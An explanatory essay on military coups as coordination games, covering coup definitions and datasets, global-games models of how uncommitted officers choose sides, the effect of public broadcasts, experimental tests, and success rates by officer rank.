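# Coups as Coordination Games and How Soldiers Decide Whom to Obey

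## What is a coup, and why does it turn on soldiers who have not taken sides?

A coup, short for the French *coup d'état* ("stroke of state"), is an illegal, open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state apparatus to remove the head of government. The people who launch it are the plotters, and the leader or government they try to remove is the incumbent. Most coups start with a small group. When the plotters move, most of the armed forces have joined neither side, and these uncommitted soldiers must decide whose orders to follow, often within hours and with poor information. Their decision matters because a few companies of troops can seize a palace or a television station but cannot hold a country if the rest of the army turns on them.

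In a recent example from Niger, on 29 August 2026, soldiers fought forces loyal to the military ruler, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, for several hours across the capital, Niamey, before the defence ministry announced that it had regained control. Tchiani had himself taken power in a coup in 2023, when he commanded the Presidential Guard and overthrew President Mohamed Bazoum. In allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026), the political scientist Salah Ben Hammou traced the failed coup to younger officers and frontline soldiers who bore the burden of a war against jihadist groups and had little say in how their superiors fought it.

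### Coups and their relatives

The definition above follows Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), the article behind one of the standard lists of coups. Each part of the definition rules something out.

A coup has to target the chief executive. Nepalese police who revolted against their officers over bad food rations committed a mutiny, because they never challenged the prime minister. Niger has had both kinds of event within two years. In 2025 soldiers at a garrison in Termit mutinied over living conditions and missing supplies, and detained the senior officers who flew in to negotiate. They gravely breached the chain of command, but their demands concerned their own treatment. The fighting in Niamey in 2026 looked like an attempt to seize power, and Powell and Thyne have provisionally recorded it in their data as a coup attempt.

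The perpetrators of a coup have to come from inside the state, which separates coups from revolutions and civil wars. Mass protest led South Korea's president Syngman Rhee to resign in 1960, but nobody within the government tried to seize power. When FMLN rebels launched their first big offensive in El Salvador in 1981, they urged soldiers to defect, but no part of the government helped them, so Powell and Thyne treat the offensive as insurgency. The definition also excludes action by foreign armies, such as the Tanzanian invasion that drove out Idi Amin of Uganda in 1979. The removal of Iran's prime minister Mohammad Mosaddeq in 1953 counts as a coup because Iranians carried it out, although it probably would not have happened without the CIA.

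The insiders who attempt a coup need not be soldiers. In 1962 Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, led a coup attempt that failed because he could not win support throughout the military. Powell and Thyne use his case to argue against definitions that count only soldiers as perpetrators. Civilians in government sometimes start a coup alone, and the army decides later whether it succeeds, so a definition limited to soldiers would tend to include the successful attempts and miss failures like Dia's.

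The attempt must also be illegal and visible, though it need not involve bloodshed. A Thai general who bluntly advised his prime minister to resign in 2008 was not attempting a coup, because he was applying political pressure and broke no law. Haiti's government arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged plot in October 2000, but this does not count as an attempt either, because no one had yet moved against the government.

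A self-coup is an illegal attempt by a sitting leader to seize or keep powers the law denies them. Powell and Thyne don't count self-coups as coups, because the executive carries out the attack rather than being its target. *Forum: A Coup at the Capitol?* (Powell, Ben Hammou and colleagues, 2022) traces the oldest use of "coup" to the seventeenth-century French writer Gabriel Naudé, who meant bold and lawless acts by princes in defence of their own rule. After the French Revolution, people began to apply the word to acts against rulers too. The narrower modern definition lets researchers compare similar events, but Powell and colleagues concede that it has led scholars to neglect events that only just miss it. Self-coups still depend on whom soldiers obey, since a president who closes parliament by force also needs troops who will do it.

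Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. They call the threshold somewhat arbitrary, but it settles awkward cases such as the Soviet Union in August 1991, where the plotters deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days before the coup collapsed.

### The record since 1950

Using these rules, Powell and Thyne counted 457 coup attempts in 94 states between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 (49.7 per cent) succeeded. Africa had 169 attempts, the Americas 145, the Middle East 72, Asia 59 and Europe 12. Outside Europe, regional success rates ranged from 46 per cent in the Middle East to 56 per cent in Asia.

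The total has since grown slowly. Cecily Brewer's *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) put it at more than 490 in July 2026. Powell and Thyne added the Niger attempt the following month and warned that larger updates would soon bring "substantial revisions", so any exact figure is provisional.

Coups were most frequent in the mid-1960s, when twelve succeeded in 1963 and another twelve in 1966. Smaller peaks followed in the mid-1970s and early 1990s. According to the Institute for Advanced Study essay *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?*, there were around a dozen attempts a year in the 1970s, and at their height coups changed governments about as often as elections did. In the decade before 2021, only about one coup a year succeeded, according to Powell and Thyne data reported in Sayed's *The Military Junta Obsession* (2026).

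Then the number rose again, mainly in Africa. The political scientist Naunihal Singh counted six successful and three failed attempts in twelve months. In *The Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), he attributed the cluster to coincidence among countries already prone to coups, and did not expect a return to Cold War levels. Ben Hammou and Powell, writing on allAfrica in December 2025, think that plotters watch and learn from one another. They counted eleven successful military takeovers and five failures in Africa since 2020, after attempts in Madagascar, Guinea-Bissau and Benin within about two months. Eleven out of sixteen is well above half, but with so few cases the difference could easily be luck.

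The familiar success rate of "about half" covers only coup attempts that came into the open. Nobody knows how many plots ended in talk or in quiet arrests, and plotters presumably move when they think their chances are good. The figure therefore gives the odds for a coup already under way, and is a much weaker guide for an officer who is only thinking about one.

Other lists give quite different totals. The largest, the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois, has 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026, more than twice the Powell and Thyne figure. Part of the gap comes from how the lists treat plots. The Cline Center includes 281 conspiracies, whereas Powell and Thyne exclude plots and rumours, arguing that the press often misses them and that governments have reason to invent them to justify repression. Marshall's *Coups d'Etat in Africa, 1946-2004* separates successful,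 attempted, plotted and alleged coups, so its total varies widely depending on which categories a reader counts.

Without conspiracies, the Cline Center still counts 880 events, so plots cannot account for the whole difference. Its list also starts five years earlier. Definitions vary too. One that Peter Nardulli and colleagues published in 2013 includes efforts to displace the top of any branch of government, so an attack on a legislature or a high court could qualify. The success rate hardly changes. Of the Cline Center's 880 events, 472 were realized coups, or 54 per cent.

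The other source of disagreement is evidence, since researchers evidently differ in what they can find and what they will believe. In *Seizing power*, a 2014 book on how coups unfold, Singh counts 471 attempts from 1950 to 2000. Powell and Thyne found fewer in a period ten years longer, even though they do not require soldiers, police or paramilitaries to take part, as Singh does. They began by merging fourteen earlier lists, then checked 1,259 alleged coups against the historical record and rejected 809. They found no sign that anything had happened in about a fifth of the rejected cases. Another fifth were plots or rumours with no open attempt, and slightly fewer were rebel fighting. Powell and Thyne relied heavily on the *New York Times* and other international media, which may have missed failed attempts in countries with few foreign reporters, although their own check found no statistically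 significant bias by region.

### Small plots and large armies

Plotters keep their numbers down because every person they approach might report them. If each officer approached has a hypothetical 2 per cent chance of informing the authorities, a plot that approaches twenty has about a two-in-three chance of staying secret. With fifty the chance falls to roughly one in three, and with two hundred it is under 2 per cent. The incumbent would almost certainly discover a conspiracy that tried to sign up most of an army in advance. The plotters therefore have to start with a fraction of the force and hope to gain the rest once they act openly.

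The February 1936 rising in Tokyo followed this pattern. Junior officers led more than a thousand soldiers, a small fraction of the Japanese army, killed several political and military leaders and occupied much of the city centre. In *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, Orbach (2017) writes that the senior command seemed divided on the first day, and that some undecided officers apparently started to think the rebels would win. The emperor then ordered the army to suppress the rising. Over the third and fourth days, the army as a whole turned against the rebels, and their own soldiers began to desert.

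The plotters in Tokyo did not fight to the end, although they probably faced a firing squad. Such restraint is common. Orbach, summarising Singh, explains that both sides in a coup belong to the same nation and want to rule the country without ruining it in a civil war. They are often reluctant to use much force, and a side that starts to lose usually surrenders or flees. Edward Luttwak writes in the preface to the revised edition of his 1968 handbook, *Coup d'État*, that coups rarely succeed if there is much shooting, and fail completely if they lead to civil war.

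The casualty figures partly support this. De Bruin (2019), in *Will there be blood?*, collected data on deaths in 377 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017 and reports that just under half of all attempts involve any fatalities. That is a low share for armed attempts to overthrow a government, but it still means that people die in many coups. Coups by senior officers are less bloody than those by junior officers and enlisted men, and coups against military rulers are less bloody than those against civilian dictators. De Bruin attributes the second difference partly to military rulers' better sense of whether a coup will succeed. A reviewer in Australian Outlook objected that Singh's account depends on soldiers caring more about avoiding bloodshed within the army than about their own interests and beliefs. De Bruin's numbers suggest that many soldiers do, but it would be unwise to assume that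 all do.

An uncommitted officer is therefore in a difficult position. The coup will probably be over soon, and it is hard to tell from inside one barracks which side is winning. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* calls choosing the wrong side "supremely dangerous". Staying in barracks offers some protection, but it also helps whichever side already holds the capital.

### Three pictures, and some terms from game theory

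Singh compares three ways scholars have described the contest for these soldiers. If a coup is a battle, the side with greater military strength and skill wins. If it is an election, the side that more of the officers and other political actors prefer wins. If it is a coordination game, soldiers join the side they expect others to join, so the side that seems likely to win does. The third account uses terms that need explaining before the three can be tested against the evidence.

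Suppose the thirty parents of a school class share news in a group on one messaging app, and a few of them would like to move to another. Most have a mild preference at best. Each mainly wants to be where the rest are, because a parent alone on the better app will miss the message about the school trip. This is a coordination game, a situation in which each person's best choice is to do what enough others do.

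The class can settle with everyone on the old app or everyone on the new one. Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning sets of choices in which nobody gains by changing only their own. An equilibrium need not be the outcome people like best. All thirty parents might prefer the new app and still spend years on the old one, each waiting for the others to switch.

Imagine that one parent writes to the other twenty-nine separately, and they all privately agree that the new app is better. They may still not move, because none of them knows what the others have heard or answered. If the same parent instead announces at a parents' evening that the group will move on Monday, everyone hears it and sees everyone else hear it. The plan is then common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The announcement is a public signal, which is information that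 everyone receives and knows the others receive. It changes what the parents will do without telling them anything new about the app. Singh took much of this reasoning from the game theorist Michael Chwe, according to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*.

In a coup, the usual public signal is a national broadcast. Soldiers also look for loyalty signals, which are statements or acts that show others which side a commander or unit has taken. A general can give one by declaring for the government, and a regiment can give one by parking its tanks outside the plotters' headquarters. Among the parents, a well-known mother gives one by posting in the old group that she has left it. A loyalty signal broadcast on national television is also a public signal, and every officer watching knows that the others have seen it.

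The comparison with the parents is imperfect because a soldier who guesses wrong may go to prison or be shot, not just miss a message. Soldiers may also care a good deal about who governs them. That preference still matters somewhat in a coordination game, but an officer who expects the other side to win has a strong reason to set it aside.

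## How can the belief that a coup will win make it win?

If a coup is a coordination game, officers' expectations about whether others will support it can be self-fulfilling either way, so knowing how officers feel about the government is not enough to predict the outcome. Game theory can narrow the possibilities, but its predictions depend heavily on what each officer knows about what the others know.

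### Where the idea came from

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described asking people in New Haven where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two could not arrange it beforehand. A majority chose Grand Central Station, and almost everyone chose noon. Noon worked because each person expected the other to think of it, even though one o'clock would have been just as good a time to meet. Schelling called such an answer a focal point.

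Gordon Tullock, another economist, explained why people would want to back the winner. In *The Paradox of Revolution* (1971), he argued that a better government benefits everyone, including people who stayed at home, so individuals have little reason to risk their lives for one. But they can affect their own reward or punishment, which depends on whether they backed the winner. He applied similar reasoning to coups in *Autocracy* (1987), where he thought most people around a ruler would hold back until they could tell who was winning.

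Michael Chwe, whose work Singh drew on, applied the idea of common knowledge to ceremonies and mass broadcasts in *Rational Ritual* (2001). *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) describes how he tested it on television advertising. Advertisers pay an unusually high price per viewer during the Super Bowl, the American football final, and Chwe found that the companies paying it sell things people want to have in common with others, such as beer or a new type of computer. A battery works equally well whoever else buys it, so its maker gains less from viewers knowing how many others are watching.

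In a passage quoted in Liberal Currents' *Forming an Opposition Media Bloc in the Network Era*, Singh calls the plotters' task "making a fact". They try to persuade the rest of the military that their victory is already certain, so that each officer joins because the others seem about to. Consistent with this, most of the officers he interviewed in Ghana said that their political beliefs had little to do with the side they took, according to War on the Rocks. They said that self-interest and responsibility for their own soldiers pushed them towards the likelier winner. These accounts may be unreliable, because they are memories of dangerous decisions and an officer who once backed a failed coup has good reason to deny political motives.

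### Two outcomes for one army

Suppose an army has 100 units of equal size. Plotters have announced a coup, and each unit's commander must decide whether to join without seeing what the others choose. Let A be the share of units that join. Let θ (theta) be the strength of the regime, measured as the share that must join to overthrow it. The coup wins if A is at least θ. A commander who joins gains b if the coup wins and loses k if it fails, and a commander who stays out gets 0. Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026) use this set-up in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* and fit it to coup data.

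Staying out can have consequences for an officer, even though its payoff is set at 0. New rulers may dismiss officers who failed to help them, and a surviving president may promote officers who stayed loyal. The simplest way to allow for this is to define b as how much better off a joiner is than a bystander if the coup wins, and k as how much worse off a joiner is if it fails.

Suppose θ is 0.4, so the coup needs 40 of the 100 units. A commander who expects the other 99 to join should join too, because the coup will win and those who join will get b rather than 0. This is true for all 100 commanders, so "everyone joins" is an equilibrium. A commander who expects nobody else to join should stay out, because one unit is too few and anyone who tried would lose k. "Nobody joins" is therefore also an equilibrium. The regime's strength, the rewards and punishments, and everyone's opinion of the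 president are the same in both cases.

Both equilibria also exist if the coup needs 5 units, or 95. One of them disappears only at the extremes. If θ is zero or less, the regime is weak enough to fall without anyone else joining. If θ is above 1, even the whole army could not remove it. For any θ in between, a unanimous revolt and no revolt at all are both equilibria, and the model gives no reason to think either is more likely.

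A commander who is unsure what the others will do can still weigh the possible gain, b, against the possible loss, k. If p is the chance that the coup wins, joining is worth pb − (1 − p)k, which is positive when p is greater than k/(b + k). The commander should therefore join if the chance of winning is above 50 per cent when the gain equals the loss, or above 25 per cent when the gain is three times the loss. But p depends on what the other commanders will do, which the model does not yet determine.

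### How a little doubt removes one of the outcomes

The calculation above assumes that every commander knows θ exactly and knows that the others know it too, which is not true of any real army. Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, studied games in which each player has a slightly different private reading of the situation. They called these global games. For games with two players and two choices, they proved that only one equilibrium remains as the errors in the readings shrink towards zero. This is the "risk-dominant" equilibrium. In a symmetric game, it is the one where each player makes the choice that is better if the other is equally likely to go either way. Morris and Shin extended the method to large numbers of players and applied it to currency crises and bank runs, where people also rush to do what they think others are about to do.

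Some made-up numbers show how a tiny error can have such a large effect. Each commander's only information about θ is a private report that may be wrong by up to 0.05 in either direction. Gain and loss are equal, so a commander joins if the odds of success are better than even.

Commanders whose reports put θ below zero think the regime will probably fall even if nobody else joins, so they join whatever they expect of the others. A commander whose report is 0.03 would have reason to stay out if no one else were joining, but knows that some colleagues probably have reports below zero and will join. With those colleagues included, the coup wins whenever θ is below about 0.045, so every commander with a report lower than that should join. Joining then becomes safer for commanders with slightly higher reports. The cutoff rises to 0.087 in the next round of reasoning, 0.124 in the one after, and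 0.496 by the fiftieth.

The same reasoning works from the other end. Commanders with reports above 1 stay out whatever the others do. Those with reports just under 1 can't count on them to join, so they stay out too, and the cutoff for staying out falls to 0.955, then to 0.913 and so on. Both cutoffs converge on 0.5, so the only pattern of behaviour left is that commanders join if their reports are below 0.5 and stay out if they are above it.

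Participation then changes abruptly. If the true θ is 0.45, every report is below the cutoff and the whole army joins, but if it is 0.55, nobody does. The two regimes could easily be mistaken for each other beforehand, yet one would face a unanimous revolt and the other none. Morris and Shin note that van Damme later connected this spread of doubt with Schelling's analysis of surprise attack, in which two sides that would both rather not fight may do so because each fears the other will attack out of fear.

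### The formula for the winning threshold

A much shorter way to find the cutoff is to consider a commander whose report falls exactly on it. The commander can form a good idea of the regime's strength from the report, but not of how the report ranks among the 100. Every rank from lowest to highest is equally likely. Since the commanders with lower reports are the ones who join, a commander at the cutoff has to treat every value of A, from nobody to everybody, as equally likely.

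Now let θ* be the winning threshold, the strongest regime a coup can still overthrow. More commanders join when the regime is weaker, so the coup wins exactly when A turns out to be at least θ*. If every value of A between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the chance of that is 1 − θ*. (The chance that A is at least 0.4, for example, is 60 per cent.) A commander at the cutoff must be indifferent between joining and staying out, which means that

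(1 − θ*)b − θ*k = 0, and therefore θ* = b/(b + k).

| Gain from winning compared with loss from failing | Lowest chance of success at which a commander joins | Winning threshold θ* |
|---|---|---|
| b = k/3 | 75% | 0.25 |
| b = k | 50% | 0.50 |
| b = 3k | 25% | 0.75 |
| b = 9k | 10% | 0.90 |

When b equals k, a coup that needs 45 of the 100 units wins and one that needs 60 fails. In the second case, all 100 commanders would gain if they all joined, but each is too unsure of the others to do it. So a regime can survive even when nearly every officer wants to be rid of it. Its unpopularity still matters, because officers who hate the president have a larger b, but the effect depends on how large b is relative to the risk.

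A change in k has two effects. A harsher punishment for failed plotters deters each commander directly and also makes each commander expect fewer others to join. Morris and Shin found this second effect in their model of currency attacks. When private information is very accurate, larger reserves protect a currency in that model only because each speculator expects the others to be less keen to attack.

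Few officers could carry out fifty rounds of reasoning during a coup, but the theory can hold even if they don't. Morris and Shin show that a player can reach the same decision by estimating θ, assuming that every level of participation is equally likely, and choosing the better option. An officer who thinks "I have no idea how many will join, so is it worth the risk?" is reasoning in close to the same way.

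The simple formula requires every commander to face the same stakes and to have little information in common with the others. Lukyanov and Makhmudova (2025) prove in *Public Communication in Regime Change games* that the threshold rises if some people attack regardless of what they hear.

### What a broadcast does that private messages cannot

Morris and Shin give an example from finance. Important figures in the markets sometimes brief hundreds of people on a conference call. These calls move prices more than one-to-one briefings with the same content, because everyone on the call also learns what everyone else has heard.

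The model can put a size on this effect. Suppose all the commanders hear a radio bulletin that gives an estimate y of the regime's strength. The bulletin is honest but imperfect, with a typical error (a standard deviation) of τ. Each commander also has a private report with a typical error of σ. If b equals k, the general equation in Baker and colleagues' paper reduces to

θ* = Φ[(σ/τ²)(θ* − y)],

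where Φ stands for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the number in brackets.

Suppose the private reports have a typical error of 0.08 and the bulletin a typical error of 0.2. A sensible commander then gives the less accurate bulletin only about 14 per cent of the weight in estimating θ. Raising the bulletin's figure for the regime's strength from 0.4 to 0.6 therefore raises each commander's estimate by less than 0.03, yet it cuts the winning threshold from 0.77 to 0.23. A coup that needed half the army would succeed after a bulletin of 0.4 and fail after one of 0.6.

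Suppose instead that each commander receives the same estimate in a private message and thinks that nobody else has received it. Each commander's own estimate moves as far as before, but the winning threshold falls only from 0.51 to 0.49. Almost all of the bulletin's effect comes from each commander knowing that the others heard it.

Suppose a commander's own report is 0.5 and the commander then hears the bulletin's figure of 0.6. The bulletin suggests that the report was a little low, so most colleagues have probably seen higher figures and will be less willing to join. They also heard the bulletin and will reason the same way about everyone else. Each step of this reasoning adds some caution, so news that barely changes anyone's view of the regime can still determine what all of them do.

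If public news becomes accurate enough, the model no longer gives a single prediction. The equation is certain to have only one solution as long as σ/τ² is no more than about 2.5. With private errors of 0.08, that guarantee requires the bulletin's typical error to be at least 0.18. If the bulletin's error is 0.1 and it puts θ at 0.5, the equation has three solutions, one just above 0, one at 0.5 and one just below 1. Almost any regime can fall in one equilibrium and almost none in another. The bulletin is still less accurate than the private reports, but it gives commanders such a strong shared starting point that their private reports reveal little about what the others will do. As in the original game, two outcomes are possible, and something else has to determine which one occurs.

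A broadcast can therefore help a coup in two ways. If there is only one equilibrium, it can change the threshold by giving everyone the same news about the regime's strength. If there are several, it can lead soldiers to settle on one simply because they all noticed the broadcast, as Schelling's New Yorkers settled on noon, even if it contains no real information. Singh's account of "making a fact" fits the second case better, since his plotters try to create an expectation whether or not their position justifies it.

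The number of channels matters too. In *Crisis without Collapse*, Ova (2026) counts city squares, single-channel broadcasting and Friday prayer networks as public signals, and personalised news feeds as private ones. Ova argues that a move from public to private signals leaves protesters with a single equilibrium, in which they attack only in extreme conditions. The single equilibrium follows from the standard theory, but whether protesters attack only in extreme conditions depends on the stakes. When the gain from success is three times the loss from failure, the formula gives a threshold of 0.75, and a regime can fall below that without being close to collapse.

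### Learning, protest and the regime's own defenders

The basic model treats each coup as if it were the first, but Little (2017), in *Coordination, Learning, and Coups*, lets officers remember past attempts. If a regime has already survived one, every officer knows that it is fairly strong and that the others know this too. Little shows that officers may then refrain from another coup, however unhappy they become, because each expects no one else to rebel.

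The chain of reasoning from the earlier example helps explain this. It started with commanders who would join even if they were alone. Once everybody knows that the regime is too strong for a lone unit, no commander would join alone, so the chain cannot start. "Nobody joins" can then remain an equilibrium even if the rewards of success grow greatly.

Little's model suggests that new regimes are prone to coups because no one has yet seen them survive one. It also suggests that poverty and unpopularity may be poor predictors of coups among regimes that have lasted. But the model also has equilibria in which officers try again later, so it doesn't imply that a regime is safe after surviving one attempt. What officers learned from an old attempt will also go out of date if the army splits or the president falls ill.

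Protest can serve some of the same purpose as a broadcast. Casper and Tyson (2014), in *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat*, model citizens deciding whether to protest and members of the elite deciding whether to join a coup. A large crowd combines what many citizens know about the regime, and the elite can all see it. In the model, the elite "overreact" to the protest, responding more strongly than its information alone would justify, for the same reason that commanders respond so strongly to the bulletin.

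If protests help plotters because everyone hears about them, the link between protests and coups should be stronger where the media are free. Casper and Tyson checked this against data and found that it is. The result supports the theory, though countries with free media differ in many other ways that could also affect how their armies respond to unrest.

Contact with a few other people is a poor substitute for this kind of publicity. Barberà and Jackson (2016), in *A Model of Protests, Revolution, and Information*, show that people may be able to revolt if they know either very little or a lot about each other's views. But if each person knows only whether a few others are willing, the only equilibrium can be one in which nobody takes part. The same reasoning would apply to an officer who telephones two friends in other garrisons. If both are hesitant, the coup may be worse off than if the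 officer had not called. Barberà and Jackson also argue that a march tells people more than social media messages do, because marching is harder than posting.

So far only the attackers have had to coordinate. In *Dual-Layered Coordination and Political Instability*, Tyson and Smith (2018) make the regime's supporters coordinate too, since they want it to survive but don't want to be the last ones defending it. The regime lasts if its basic capacity plus the active support it receives outweighs the rebellion. Suppose, for illustration, that the basic capacity is worth 0.2 and the supporters up to 0.5. Bringing the regime down then takes 70 per cent of its opponents if all the supporters turn out, but only 20 per cent if they all desert. The regime's strength therefore depends partly on how strong its own supporters think it is, so θ is no longer a fixed fact that everyone is trying to guess.

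Punishing opponents deters them and also encourages supporters, who now expect fewer opponents to turn out. Paying supporters well keeps them loyal and also discourages opponents. Tyson and Smith conclude that rulers will treat repression and rewards as substitutes, relying on repression when they have few supporters who matter and on rewards when they have many.

They also find that public news affects both groups equally, even if the supporters have much better private information, because well-informed insiders have to follow the news that badly informed outsiders will act on. A president therefore can't secure the loyalty of palace staff just by showing them private evidence that all is well, because they will still worry about what everyone else believes. *Media Freedom in the Shadow of a Coup* presents a model in which well-informed citizens may protest against a ruler, but may also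 protest to bring a ruler back after a palace coup, so a free press can either threaten or protect a ruler.

Tyson and Smith's model implies that better public information helps analysts forecast coups only up to a point. Beyond that point, the people involved can all coordinate on the same information, so several outcomes become possible, and an analyst needs to know which one they will settle on.

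### How well the model holds up

Economists have tested global games in the laboratory, mostly on students playing for small sums. *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004) compared groups who all knew the true state of the game with groups who had only private information about it. Both kinds of group behaved much the same, although in theory the difference should matter a great deal, because common knowledge allows several equilibria and private information only one. People with common knowledge were somewhat more willing to take the risk that would benefit everyone, and those with private information came closer to the predicted cutoff. Changes in the payoffs had the predicted effects.

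In *Information quality and regime change*, Helland, Iachan and colleagues (2021) varied how accurate the private information was. They put 160 students into groups of ten. In each decision, a student could take a safe 20 units or join an attack, which paid an amount Y if enough of the group joined and nothing otherwise. A higher Y meant a larger prize and a weaker regime. At a Y of 50, for instance, the attack needed five of the ten. The students saw only an estimate of Y, which could be wrong by up to 10 in half the groups and up to 20 in the others.

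As the theory predicts, about 90 per cent of the students attacked when their estimate was above some cutoff and not when it was below. The theory also predicted that noisier estimates would make students bolder, lowering the cutoff from 41.4 to 37.8, but they made students more cautious. Helland and colleagues suggest that this happened because people reason only a few steps ahead. An earlier experiment they describe, by Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter, fits this explanation. Players could solve its two-person games in only four rounds of reasoning, and those with private information settled on the predicted equilibrium.

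The formula b/(b + k) doesn't depend on how noisy the private reports are, so Helland and colleagues' result doesn't directly contradict it. In the 2004 experiment, the theory's predictions about payoffs did better than its predictions about information. That is awkward for the theory of coups, because its claims about broadcasts rest on the part about information. But these experiments varied what people knew about the state of the game, and didn't test what happens when somebody announces on television that the coup has won.

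In *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games*, Baker and colleagues call the experimental support for global games "limited", citing Heinemann (2024). Heinemann reports that the theory correctly predicts a high proportion of choices when all players are alike. When players have different stakes, it predicts less well than a rule of thumb that treats every level of participation as equally likely. People may be following this simple rule, which gives the same answer as the full theory only when everyone is in the same position.

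A general may command a third of the army and a captain one company, and officers act one after another, watching who has already moved. Suppose a coup needs 60 of the 100 units and b equals k. If all the commanders choose at once, the coup fails, because 0.6 is above the threshold of 0.5. If a general with 30 units joins first and everyone sees it, the coup needs only 30 of the remaining 70, or 43 per cent, which is below the threshold, so it wins. The result depends on who moves first and whether the others find out, which the basic model leaves out. Morris and Shin report a similar difficulty in work on currency crises with one large trader and many small ones, where the outcome depends on how well informed the large trader is compared with the rest.

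Another objection is that private information doesn't stay private for long. Morris and Shin discuss it in a later paper with Muhamet Yildiz, *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*. People who need to coordinate usually produce public information in the process, and market prices are the standard example. In a coup, everyone can see tanks appear at a crossroads, a radio station change its programme and a minister resign. Each event may move the game back towards having more than one equilibrium. The prediction of a single equilibrium is probably most useful for the first hours of a coup, when officers know least about each other.

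The news also comes from people who want to win. Plotters announce that the whole army is with them, and the government announces that it has everything under control. Lukyanov and Makhmudova model this kind of contest between a regime and an opposition leader. In their model, a regime on the brink of collapse gives up on propaganda while its opponent keeps going. But they assume that people take what they hear at face value. Officers who know both sides have reasons to lie would discount the announcements and look for signals that are harder to fake, such as a rival commander appearing on screen to support the coup.

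Nobody can measure θ before a coup, and b and k exist mostly in officers' minds. Afterward, anyone can explain a success by saying the regime must have been below the threshold, or a failure by saying it must have been above. To test the theory, researchers have to find cases where it predicts a different winner than firepower or popularity would.

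## Is it coordination, firepower or popularity that decides coups?

The coordination account is strongest in explaining how soldiers behave once a coup has begun. Firepower and popularity matter too, partly because they affect what officers expect their colleagues to do. Comparisons across hundreds of coups are less conclusive than they seem, because plotters tend to wait until they have a fair chance of success.

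### Where the accounts disagree

The view of coups as battles owes most to Luttwak's handbook. According to Orbach, Luttwak stresses secrecy, speed, intelligence and tactical skill, and assumes that the more competent side will probably win. Luttwak warns against much shooting, so "battle" is a slightly unfair label, but in his account the result depends mainly on how well the plotters carry out their plan. He didn't think this made coups easy to forecast. Anderson (2016), in *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*, quotes him calling them "mortal enemies of orderly hypotheses and concepts" because they depend on the ambitions of a few well-placed people.

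If a coup is an election, very few people may have a vote. A historian of Nazi Germany told Orbach that the July 1944 plot against Hitler was the country's last election, in which only the generals voted and nearly all of them chose Hitler.

Civilians with money or influence may also matter. Gläßel, González and Scharpf (2020), in *Grist to the mill of subversion*, studied countries fighting insurgencies between 1950 and 2005. Strikes made a coup attempt more likely, but demonstrations, riots and guerrilla attacks did not. They argue that strikes cost business owners money, which makes them powerful allies for discontented officers. Officers and business leaders worked closely together before Argentina's 1976 coup. In Venezuela in the mid-1960s, the insurgents failed to mobilise workers, business owners had less reason to want a takeover, and the officers did not attempt one. These findings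 help explain why officers launch coups, but not why some succeed.

Public support for a coup is also hard to measure in advance. Good Authority's reviewer of Singh's book had once argued that another coup in Lesotho was unlikely because surveys showed that an overwhelming majority of citizens rejected military rule. Singh replied with the example of Mali, and the reviewer conceded that earlier surveys do not reliably predict whether the public will support a coup.

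On Singh's account, unpopular plotters can win, popular ones can fail, and officers may join a side that is actually losing. It also implies that a broadcast presenting the coup as finished should sway more soldiers than one justifying it.

Suppose two coups threaten the same president. One is led by a popular colonel who commands the only tank battalion in the capital. The other is led by an unpopular chief of staff who commands no troops directly but persuades all the regional commanders to appear beside him on television. The colonel has more firepower and more popular support, but according to the coordination account, the chief of staff is more likely to succeed. Real coups seldom separate coordination, firepower and popularity this clearly, because generals who can assemble the regional commanders usually have tanks as well.

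### Generals, colonels and captains

Singh's main statistical evidence is his list of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. He included failures, which earlier writers had mostly ignored, because studying only successful coups can't show why they succeed. In a passage that Anderson quotes, Singh counts an attempt as successful if it displaced the government for at least a week and the new government was substantively different. Of the 471 attempts, 238 succeeded, or 51 per cent. Singh found at least one attempt in 80 per cent of sub-Saharan African countries, 76 per cent of those in North Africa and the Middle East, 67 per cent in Latin America and 50 per cent in Asia.

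Singh sorted the coup attempts by their leaders' rank. Generals usually lead coups from the top. Majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels lead coups from the middle, and captains, more junior officers or enlisted men lead coups from the bottom. Of the 471 attempts, 197 came from the middle or the bottom. According to Orbach, Singh found that the chance of success rises with rank.

Colonels are the most useful group for comparing the theories because they lead the army's fighting units. If firepower decided coups, colonels should do at least as well as generals, who mostly have to act through them. They don't, which Singh attributes to generals having more "soft power". Generals can call meetings, use old connections and control what other officers hear, which helps them make a coup look like a settled matter.

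The gap is large in more recent data from *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021), which lists 477 military coup attempts between 1950 and 2017. It separates "elite officers", who already belong to the political elite, from "combat officers", who do not. Elite officers succeeded in 76.4 per cent of their attempts and combat officers in 29 per cent. The paper's counts imply 146 successes in 191 attempts by elite officers and 83 in 286 by combat officers.

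These groups don't match Singh's ranks exactly. Gamal Abdel Nasser was a colonel both when he led the Egyptian coup of 1952 and when he pushed aside General Naguib in 1954. Albrecht and colleagues count the first as a combat-officer coup, even though Naguib took part, and the second as an elite-officer coup, because by then Nasser sat on the ruling junta. At least 49 of their combat-officer coups had a general among the plotters, and at least 40 elite-officer coups had none. A seat in the government may therefore matter more than military rank.

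The gap between insiders and outsiders also accounts for most of the difference in success rates between regions. The table below shows the success rate each region would have if elite officers and combat officers there each succeeded at their worldwide rates, based on counts of attempts from Albrecht and colleagues.

| Region | Attempts | Share led by combat officers | Success rate expected from that share | Actual success rate |
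|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 181 | 66% | 45% | 46% |
| Americas | 142 | 58% | 49% | 50% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 77 | 62% | 47% | 47% |
| Asia | 62 | 45% | 55% | 56% |
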